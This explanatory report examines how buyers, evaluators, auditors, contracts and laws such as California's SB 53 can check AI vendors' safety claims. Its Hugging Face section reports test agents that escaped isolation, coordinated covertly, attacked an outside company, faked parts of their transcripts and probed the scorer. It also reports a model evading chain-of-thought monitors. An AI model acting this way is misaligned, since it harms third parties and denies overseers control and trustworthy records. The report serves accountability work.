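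Tang proposes three steps. First, the vendor would put a hash in the name of each deployed version and run the model so that others can replay its outputs exactly. Second, it would run the system card's tests inside a trusted execution environment that records every input and output. Third, it would place a copy of the deployed system in escrow and commit in advance to when it will release the copy, for example once public models are at least as capable in every tracked area of risk. After the release, people could check the old hashes and transcripts themselves.

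The first step does little on its own, because a vendor could publish one model's hash and serve another model. It must be combined with attestation of the live service, or with a check by someone who has the weights and can replay the outputs. The second step would make it hard to leave failures out of a recorded run, but a vendor could still run the tests several times and publish the best recording unless it had to disclose every attempt. The third could take years, since a vendor has good reason not to release a model that can break into well-defended systems. Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs in the meantime. These can show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model's weights, but Cai and colleagues note that they still require a lot of extra computation for large models.

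The hash would also have to cover more than the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so a hash of the weights alone could be identical for customers with and without Anthropic's strict cyber classifiers. A hash of the whole deployed configuration would differ, but Anthropic would have to publish one for each access tier and a new one whenever it adjusted a filter.

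## What can outside evaluators, contracts and certificates confirm for the customer?

Outside evaluators can see things that customers can't, because vendors give them access to unreleased models, versions with the filters off, and sometimes internal records. To use the findings, a customer has to know which version the evaluators tested, and whether they tested the model's abilities or the mitigations.

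### The evaluators in the Astra card

SecureBio did both kinds of test on Astra. It used a pre-release version and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the trained refusals, to measure how much the model could help with biological weapons. OpenAI's production classifiers were off for these tests. SecureBio also had access to two configurations with mitigations on, and the 82.9% refusal score comes from that part of the testing.

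The score doesn't show what a particular customer has, because OpenAI doesn't say which of the two configurations produced it or which products and access tiers use that configuration.

According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts on the same test, so Astra improved on Sol but still fell short of them. SecureBio tested Sol's mitigations only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations, so the first customers had no outside result to consult.

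A refusal score also doesn't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. SecureBio cautioned in its assessment of GPT-5.5 that it had not systematically tested the mitigations against jailbreaks. Scores go out of date. In the three months when SecureBio was finishing its refusal test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, which SecureBio attributes to new refusals at the API level. Repeated outside tests can therefore reveal that a vendor has turned on a new mitigation, but an old score can mislead customers.

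According to its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses which arrangement applies. It never accepts payment that depends on the outcome. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some questions private to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the shared ones.

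Irregular, a security company, tested Astra's ability to attack computer systems. On its main set of challenges, which use real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest group. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. A buyer can learn from this how much harm the mitigations have to prevent, but not whether they exist, are turned on, or work. Irregular reports no test of refusals or classifiers and doesn't disclose in its article who paid for the work.

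The four firms that tried to jailbreak Astra had the most relevant access. But OpenAI published their result itself and didn't name them, so customers can't look for the firms' own accounts or find out about their other business with OpenAI.

Vendors can also choose which outside results to publicise. xAI cites LatchBio's refusal test as evidence for Grok 4.6, describing the model as the only system to score above 50% both at refusing disguised hazardous tasks and at completing routine biological work. Grok 4.6 may well have a real lead, but a model could score above 50% on both while failing nearly half the tasks in each set.

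Government testers depend less on vendors for money. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, although some systems had become much harder to break. This is useful evidence on whether mitigations work in general, but not on whether a specific mitigation is switched on for a given customer. Government testers also have reasons to leave details out of their reports. UK AISI summarises a proposal from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should explain their purpose and methods clearly but withhold hazardous datasets and insights into jailbreaks.

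### Would OpenAI's mitigations have prevented the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to turn known software flaws into working exploits. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, the company behind the model repository. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it believed, "based on retrospective testing", that its production mitigations at the time would have prevented the incident.

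This claim matters to customers because the agents ran without those mitigations. If OpenAI is right, the incident provides evidence about how it secures its research but little about the product it sells.

The evidence is in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it had published six days earlier, and has three parts:

- OpenAI's filters against dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. OpenAI gives no detection rate.
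- In preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its original level when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in Codex.
- Codex also has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks commands that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

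The first part of the claim is probably the strongest for ordinary customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, completed only 5% of exploit-writing tasks under standard access, so the production system would have stopped much of ExploitGym before the agents got far. Under Daybreak Blue it completed 90%, so the claim is less reassuring for vetted security teams, who are also the customers most likely to give an agent this kind of work.

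The Codex result is a large reduction, but it doesn't amount to prevention when many agents are running, as they were in the incident. If 20,000 agents run and half of them would normally try to break into something outside their task, a hundredfold reduction still leaves 100 that try. Few customers run tests on this scale, and the other layers would probably stop some of the 100.

Auto-review has a different limitation, because OpenAI tested it on past runs. Replaying a run shows whether the reviewer would have objected to a recorded action, but not what the agent would have done after being blocked, which matters because these agents were very persistent. Auto-review is also a mode that OpenAI recommends, so it can only help customers who use it.

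In its August document, OpenAI said the mitigations "would have detected" the incident as unsafe, and in its September document it made the stronger claim that they would have prevented it. Inside OpenAI, detection had already failed to lead to prevention. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. The comparison isn't exact, because many of the production mitigations block automatically without waiting for somebody to read an alert.

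Outside researchers investigated the incident but didn't check this claim. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on what the agents did and why. Its scope didn't include OpenAI's planned fixes or confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report, which the researchers didn't see before publication. The joint report also came out before OpenAI made the stronger claim.

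The investigators had much better access than a customer could expect, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They took no payment, but accepted free API credits and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators stated publicly that, except where they had noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclosed that they had made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stood by their conclusions.

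A second account is worth having because it can differ from the vendor's. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. The two accounts also seem to differ on tampering, which affects the retrospective tests. METR found that agents had successfully faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, for example by making one command look like another, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both could be right if they examined different records, but somebody would need to settle this before trusting a test that replays the logs.

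The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a fuller inquiry that would establish which mitigations were active and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes. METR acknowledges that such an inquiry could take weeks or months. Until someone conducts one, OpenAI's claim is plausible for standard customers, but the only evidence for it comes from OpenAI's tests of its own product.

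### Time, money and independence

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that evaluators have three main difficulties: the science of testing is weak, vendors have most of the bargaining power, and many evaluators have some conflict of interest.

Testing is weak partly because results may not hold outside the conditions of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation. This is a problem for customers because they use whole systems. Models may also detect a test and behave better during it. Evaluators still think their work is useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

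SecureBio's work on Astra illustrates the bargaining problem. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for the evaluation, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators that SecureBio helped write, says independent evaluations often need at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment because time was short. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms, and he wants the law to require outside evaluations.

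Financial ties put subtler pressure on evaluators. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one vendor, but they would still depend on the industry, and the fund wouldn't give them access to the models.

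In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, set out best practice for third-party evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). But Conrad Stosz, chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now".

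### Auditors inside the company

In mid-September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement. An embedded evaluator could check things that a black-box test can't, such as whether a filter is connected to every product, or how many accounts the vendor has banned by mistake.

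Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote companies' use of Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Whether customers benefit also depends on what the evaluators can publish. If Accenture finds a gap and tells only Anthropic, Anthropic may fix it, but customers still can't tell whether the published list was accurate.

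The White House accord of 29 September is weaker. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA made a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. An auditor could satisfy the pledge by reviewing a company's procedures without testing any classifiers, so customers will need to see the scope of the first audits before they can tell what the audits confirm.

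*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes from a group led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on audit standards. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. A typical evaluation has a different scope and might measure a model's abilities without checking any of the vendor's claims.

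*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels. An audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, covers a system over a limited period, while AAL-4 requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading developers. A buyer could use the levels to judge how much confidence to place in an audit. The audits would also cover areas that customers can't test, including information security and how a company makes safety decisions.

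Even a good audit at the lowest level describes a period that has ended, and the vendor could change a threshold the following week. The most useful audit for a customer would list the products and access tiers it covered and commit the vendor to reporting changes until the next audit.

### What a buyer can put in a contract

Enterprise customers can ask for promises about their own account, which no public document provides. One reason to ask is that AI systems can change in real time, which makes oversight harder, according to *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026) from ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI. ForHumanity advises buyers to bring in experts, understand the terms of use and arrange robust monitoring.

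The table below applies this to a hospital that wants Astra's biology mitigations turned on for its staff. The wording is only an example, and a vendor may refuse some of it, especially for a small customer.

| Term | Possible wording | What the hospital gets |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The misuse filter reads every request from this account, including requests through a reseller | A remedy if the filter turns out to be off |
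| Audit right | An independent auditor may sample the account's requests and see the filter's record for each | Evidence that the filter is on |
| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it loosens or removes a listed mitigation | Time to test again or leave |
| Performance term | The system refuses an agreed share of dangerous prompts and answers an agreed share of harmless ones, on a test kept by an outside evaluator | Evidence that the mitigations work |

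A warranty is a promise that something is true, with consequences if it isn't. It doesn't confirm the claim, but it gives the vendor a reason to check before signing. The wording has to be specific. A promise of "industry-standard safeguards" would be hard to enforce because the two sides could disagree about what it covers. The hospital should check the cap on damages, because a small cap makes even a precise warranty worth little.

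An audit right can produce stronger evidence. Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the hospital's requests at random and finds a filter record for every one. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the filter missed fewer than about 1% of requests in the period. The auditor doesn't need to know the threshold or the reason for each decision, so the vendor can keep both secret. But if the hospital has also negotiated zero data retention, there may be no records to sample. The hospital could ask the vendor to record that the filter ran on each request, without keeping the text.

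Vendors can fairly object to giving advance notice of every change, because they sometimes need to respond to a new attack within hours. A contract can therefore require advance notice only when the vendor loosens a mitigation, and prompt notice afterwards when it tightens one. A hospital would want to hear about both, since a tighter filter could block its researchers.

Buyers also send vendors security questionnaires. These are cheap, but the vendor answers them itself, and a truthful answer can mislead. VentureBeat reports that malicious software known as the TanStack worm compromised two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026. OpenAI was already rolling out settings that would have prevented the download, but those two devices didn't have them yet. If a buyer had asked whether OpenAI had such a control, "yes" would have been accurate. The buyer would have learned more by asking what share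 of devices had the control on a given date. Buyers should likewise ask which products and accounts have classifiers turned on, and since when.

Government buyers can make documents a condition of sale. In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies buying large language models to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, resources for users, and a model, system or data card. These requirements, which may have changed since, were mainly meant to keep out models with an ideological slant, so an agency could collect every document without learning whether a misuse filter is turned on for its account.

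### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

Trust-centre pages often display two credentials, a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. For both, the vendor normally pays the auditor and chooses which parts of its business the audit covers.

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on the controls a service company uses to protect its systems and customers' data. It always covers security, and can cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls are suitably designed at one date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months, which makes it better evidence. Vendors usually share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement.

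The SOC 2 criteria don't require a model to refuse anything. A vendor could include a misuse classifier among the controls that the accountant examines, and the report might then confirm that the classifier was running, but it wouldn't show how many dangerous requests got through. SOC 2 is more useful for access controls and network security, which customers can't test and which help protect the model's weights. The report might cover only the systems that hold customers' data, so a buyer should check that it also covers the ones that hold the weights.

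ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To get a certificate, a company has to show that it assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls, and reviews whether they work. The auditor might look at records of classifier tests. But the certificate covers the management system, not a model, and the standard sets no minimum refusal rate, so two certified vendors could have very different filters.

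A buyer should ask for the ISO certificate's scope and the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company adopted and justifies the ones it left out. The scope may cover the vendor's own API but not a reseller's service. A buyer who plans to use Astra through Amazon Bedrock, for instance, would need to check the scope of both OpenAI's and Amazon's certificates.

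## What does the law require vendors to publish, and what happens when a statement is disputed?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large vendors to publish a safety framework, whereas ISO certification is voluntary. The act also requires these vendors to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids them to mislead people about whether they do.

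### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most duties concerning mitigations fall on large developers, and only they face the law's fines.

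A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies as a result, how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate before deployment, and how it uses third parties to assess whether they work. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require any particular mitigation. A framework could leave out classifiers, as long as the vendor described some approach to mitigation and then followed it. The vendor must review the framework every year, and has 30 days to publish any material change with a justification.

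The second document is a transparency report, due by the time the vendor deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card can serve as the report. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and "other steps taken" to fulfil the framework. The law doesn't list mitigations as a separate item, so they appear mainly under those "other steps". A vendor doesn't have to list the products, access tiers or resellers that a mitigation covers.

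The law also covers only catastrophic risks, roughly those in which one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. SB 53 therefore doesn't require vendors to publish anything about self-harm filters or patient privacy, which a hospital might care about. Vendors must publish a new report when they substantially modify the *model*, and each vendor's own framework explains which modifications are substantial enough. A vendor that loosens a classifier without changing the model's weights can probably argue that it doesn't have to publish a new report.

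Vendors may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, so a customer can expect to learn that something is missing. They must also keep the full version for five years.

Some information goes only to officials. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these reports through public-records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual account of incidents, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so customers may learn that a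 vendor had a serious incident but not which vendor it was.

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. A vendor that wrongly believed its filter covered every product might qualify for this exemption if it had checked, but would be less likely to if it hadn't.

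A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that can be fined, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so the same misleading sentence in three system cards might be one violation or three. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law gives customers no claim of their own.

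The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general. Customers can't invoke this provision, but it could be the most useful one for them, because an employee may know whether a filter is connected to a product when nobody outside the company can find out.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without mitigations required by its own Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was treating the model as High for cybersecurity, a level no earlier launch had reached, though it wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that this model reached it.

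The Midas Project argued that the model's High rating for cybersecurity triggered mitigations meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute was not about the mitigations against misuse that OpenAI lists for this model in *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers. Those are training to refuse clearly malicious requests, and classifiers that send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

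OpenAI replied that the High rating alone didn't trigger the extra mitigations. It read the framework as requiring them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

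If a High rating alone triggers the mitigations, OpenAI's rating of its own model is enough to decide the dispute against it. If autonomy is also necessary, OpenAI has to show that the model didn't have it, and its evidence for that was fairly thin. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That seems right, because a vendor that can explain an ambiguous promise in the same document that announces the product can choose the explanation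 that fits the product.

According to Nolan, the allegation was based on comparing OpenAI's framework with what the company had published about the model. There is no sign that anyone outside OpenAI examined a deployed configuration. But OpenAI argued that the mitigations weren't required and didn't say they were running, which suggests that at least some weren't. A customer couldn't have learned this from a black-box test, because a monitor for deception leaves no trace in an ordinary answer.

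California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use of its models.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it, and OpenAI says it sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. Because SB 53 penalises a vendor for breaking its "frontier AI framework", a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may now be harder to enforce, although the ban on misleading statements would still apply to it.

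The new framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes tiers of increasing danger, from one to three, for every category except harmful manipulation. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since broken SB 53 at least three times, with the releases of GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the three system cards assigns a tier or has sections matching the four categories.

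OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices line up with particular regulations. The cards contain assessments under the Preparedness Framework, including Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity.

This is a fairly good answer for cybersecurity. Tier 3 in the new framework describes a model that, with tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's definition of Critical is close to this, so a reader who knows that Astra is Critical loses little by not seeing the "Tier 3" label.

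That answer is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess as a category. Tier 2 for loss of control includes the ability to reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read the model's chain of thought. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in adversarial tests, so a customer might reasonably wonder whether it belongs in Tier 2. The card gives no tier, so the customer has to guess from individual test results.

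The omission is less clearly illegal than the accusation suggests. OpenAI committed to using tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable", and it labels most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. However, SB 53 requires vendors to summarise in the transparency report the assessments they carry out under their frameworks and the results. If OpenAI did place Astra in a tier for loss of control, the result arguably belonged in the card. If it didn't, it would have to explain why a tier was inappropriate or impracticable for the model it considered its most dangerous. The Midas Project's case is weakest on harmful manipulation, because OpenAI's framework doesn't define a tier for that risk.

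This allegation, too, is based on a comparison of one set of published documents with another. OpenAI could answer most of it by adding a table to each card, without changing the product. Forlini reports that OpenAI has committed to mitigations for each tier, which would make the missing tiers more serious. But in the framework's section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures suited to the model and its deployment, so customers couldn't tell which filters to expect even from a published tier.

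### California's lawsuit

By the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena compels a company to hand over information. It isn't a finding that the company broke any rule, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes. Bonta filed a lawsuit on 16 November.

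The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support an unfair competition claim, because that law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. The Midas Project's allegations would make a much simpler test of SB 53, though, because this case concerns an attack and what OpenAI had said beforehand about its precautions.

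The state alleges that OpenAI misled users and the public by repeatedly assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and later admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

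California also alleges, just as importantly for customers, that OpenAI puts safeguards in its publicly released models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. The state is therefore challenging how OpenAI runs its laboratory, and it assumes in its opening argument that the products have mitigations. A win for either side wouldn't show whether ChatGPT had a listed filter.

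OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the ones he considers risky. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) adds that his office describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable".

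The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The state says its subpoenas produced only a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively and will continue to. If the state is even partly right, a government with subpoena power has struggled for months to get internal records, so a customer would probably learn little from a questionnaire.

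### When a false statement is deception

A similar federal law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, forbids deceptive business practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably on a point that would affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Leaving out a fact can also be deceptive if it makes the rest of the claim misleading.

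The closest precedent for a missing mitigation is probably the FTC's 2020 case against Zoom, the video-call company. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which should mean that only the people on a call can access its content. The FTC alleged that Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. Zoom settled and agreed to run a security programme assessed by outsiders. Zoom's claim was specific, customers relied on it, and most of them couldn't check it, all of which would also be true if an AI vendor advertised a misuse filter that wasn't running.

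For claims about how well something works, the issue is whether the company has evidence. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software, of claiming without adequate support that its product was free of racial and gender bias. A vendor that publishes a refusal rate should expect the same demand for evidence. If the vendor ran the test and described it accurately, a customer getting a lower rate with different prompts wouldn't make the claim deceptive.

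OpenAI's two descriptions of its monitor for unwanted actions would be a harder case for the FTC, or for California under SB 53. If the short overview does overstate the monitor's coverage, a developer who relied on it could have built an agent on an unmonitored interface. OpenAI would reply that it had published the exception in the system card. That is a decent defence against a charge of bad faith, but a weaker one if the developer had no reason to open the system card. A regulator would have to check the interface as well as read the documents.

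A vaguer statement would be legally safer for the vendor. A court is unlikely to find that the phrase "robust safeguards" misled anyone about a particular filter, and a statement qualified by "may" or "in higher risk use cases" could be true of almost any configuration.

Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can if the company later breaks an order. California's unfair competition law lets people sue for an injunction or their money back if they lost money or property because of a deceptive practice. A hospital that paid for Astra because of a specific false statement about its biology filter might qualify. It seems unsettled whether a customer could use the same law to sue over a breach of SB 53, since only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

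### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act requires vendors to disclose different information to different audiences. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including how they tested the model, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also inform *downstream providers*, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. For the public, they must publish a summary of the training data, which has little to do with mitigations.

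The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test these models adversarially, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with these duties. A company that signs its safety chapter sends the AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model, including its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The company publishes summaries of these documents only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out material whose publication would weaken its mitigations.

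OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* both as its published summary under the Code and for California. European and Californian readers therefore see the same amount of the framework, while the AI Office receives more.

European customers who build on a model are better off. A hospital that makes its own patient chatbot with Astra would probably count as a downstream provider, but one whose staff only use ChatGPT would not. The first hospital is entitled to documentation that gives it a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The required contents include the acceptable use policy and how the model interacts with outside software, but the list doesn't mention classifier thresholds or error rates. The hospital can also file a complaint with the AI Office, which, unlike customers, can demand access to the model through an API or source code and test it. The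 maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a large vendor could be fined much more than under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law. The agreement the governor announced when she signed it in December 2025 requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers and publish annual reports. Those reports could be useful to customers if they name companies. Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit from 2028, which the other two states do not.

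| Law | What the vendor must do | What a customer may see |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report incidents to the state | The framework and the report, with redactions |
| EU AI Act | Document the model for the AI Office and for companies that build on it; mitigate systemic risks | A training-data summary; usually a summary of the safety framework; model documentation for companies that build on the model |
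| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | The protocols and the new office's annual reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Whatever part of the audit becomes public |

The Illinois audits could add more than the other state laws do if auditors compare a vendor's framework with the running system. If they compare the framework only with the system card, they would repeat what the Midas Project did, though with better access.

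### Do these laws reward vague promises?

SB 53 penalizes vendors for breaking their own rules, so a vendor that makes few rules runs little risk of a penalty. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, says the law sets a low bar, requiring a vendor to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and not violate it. Suppose one vendor promises to block 95% of dangerous biology requests on every product, and another promises "appropriate mitigations". If both block 90%, only the first has broken a promise, although both vendors' customers are equally well protected. A cautious lawyer would advise the first vendor to switch to the second's vaguer promise, which the law allows if the vendor publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

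The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" in OpenAI's framework would probably protect the company if the dispute over tiers ever reached a court. The phrase may also be honest, given how immature the science of measuring loss of control is. An outsider can't easily tell whether a vendor included such a qualification for accuracy or for legal protection.

The incentive has some limits. The ban on misleading statements applies however loose the framework is, and a vendor that keeps weakening its promises has to do so publicly. The state could also argue that a framework with too little content doesn't "describe" an approach and so fails to comply, though nobody knows where that threshold is.

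The law's other weakness is how compliance is checked. The advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Much as ARI had predicted, a watchdog read the documents the following year and journalists reported its findings. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rated the law "vague" on safety and accountability, partly because it doesn't mandate independent audits, but found the volume of disclosure strong. Even OpenAI argued in August that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

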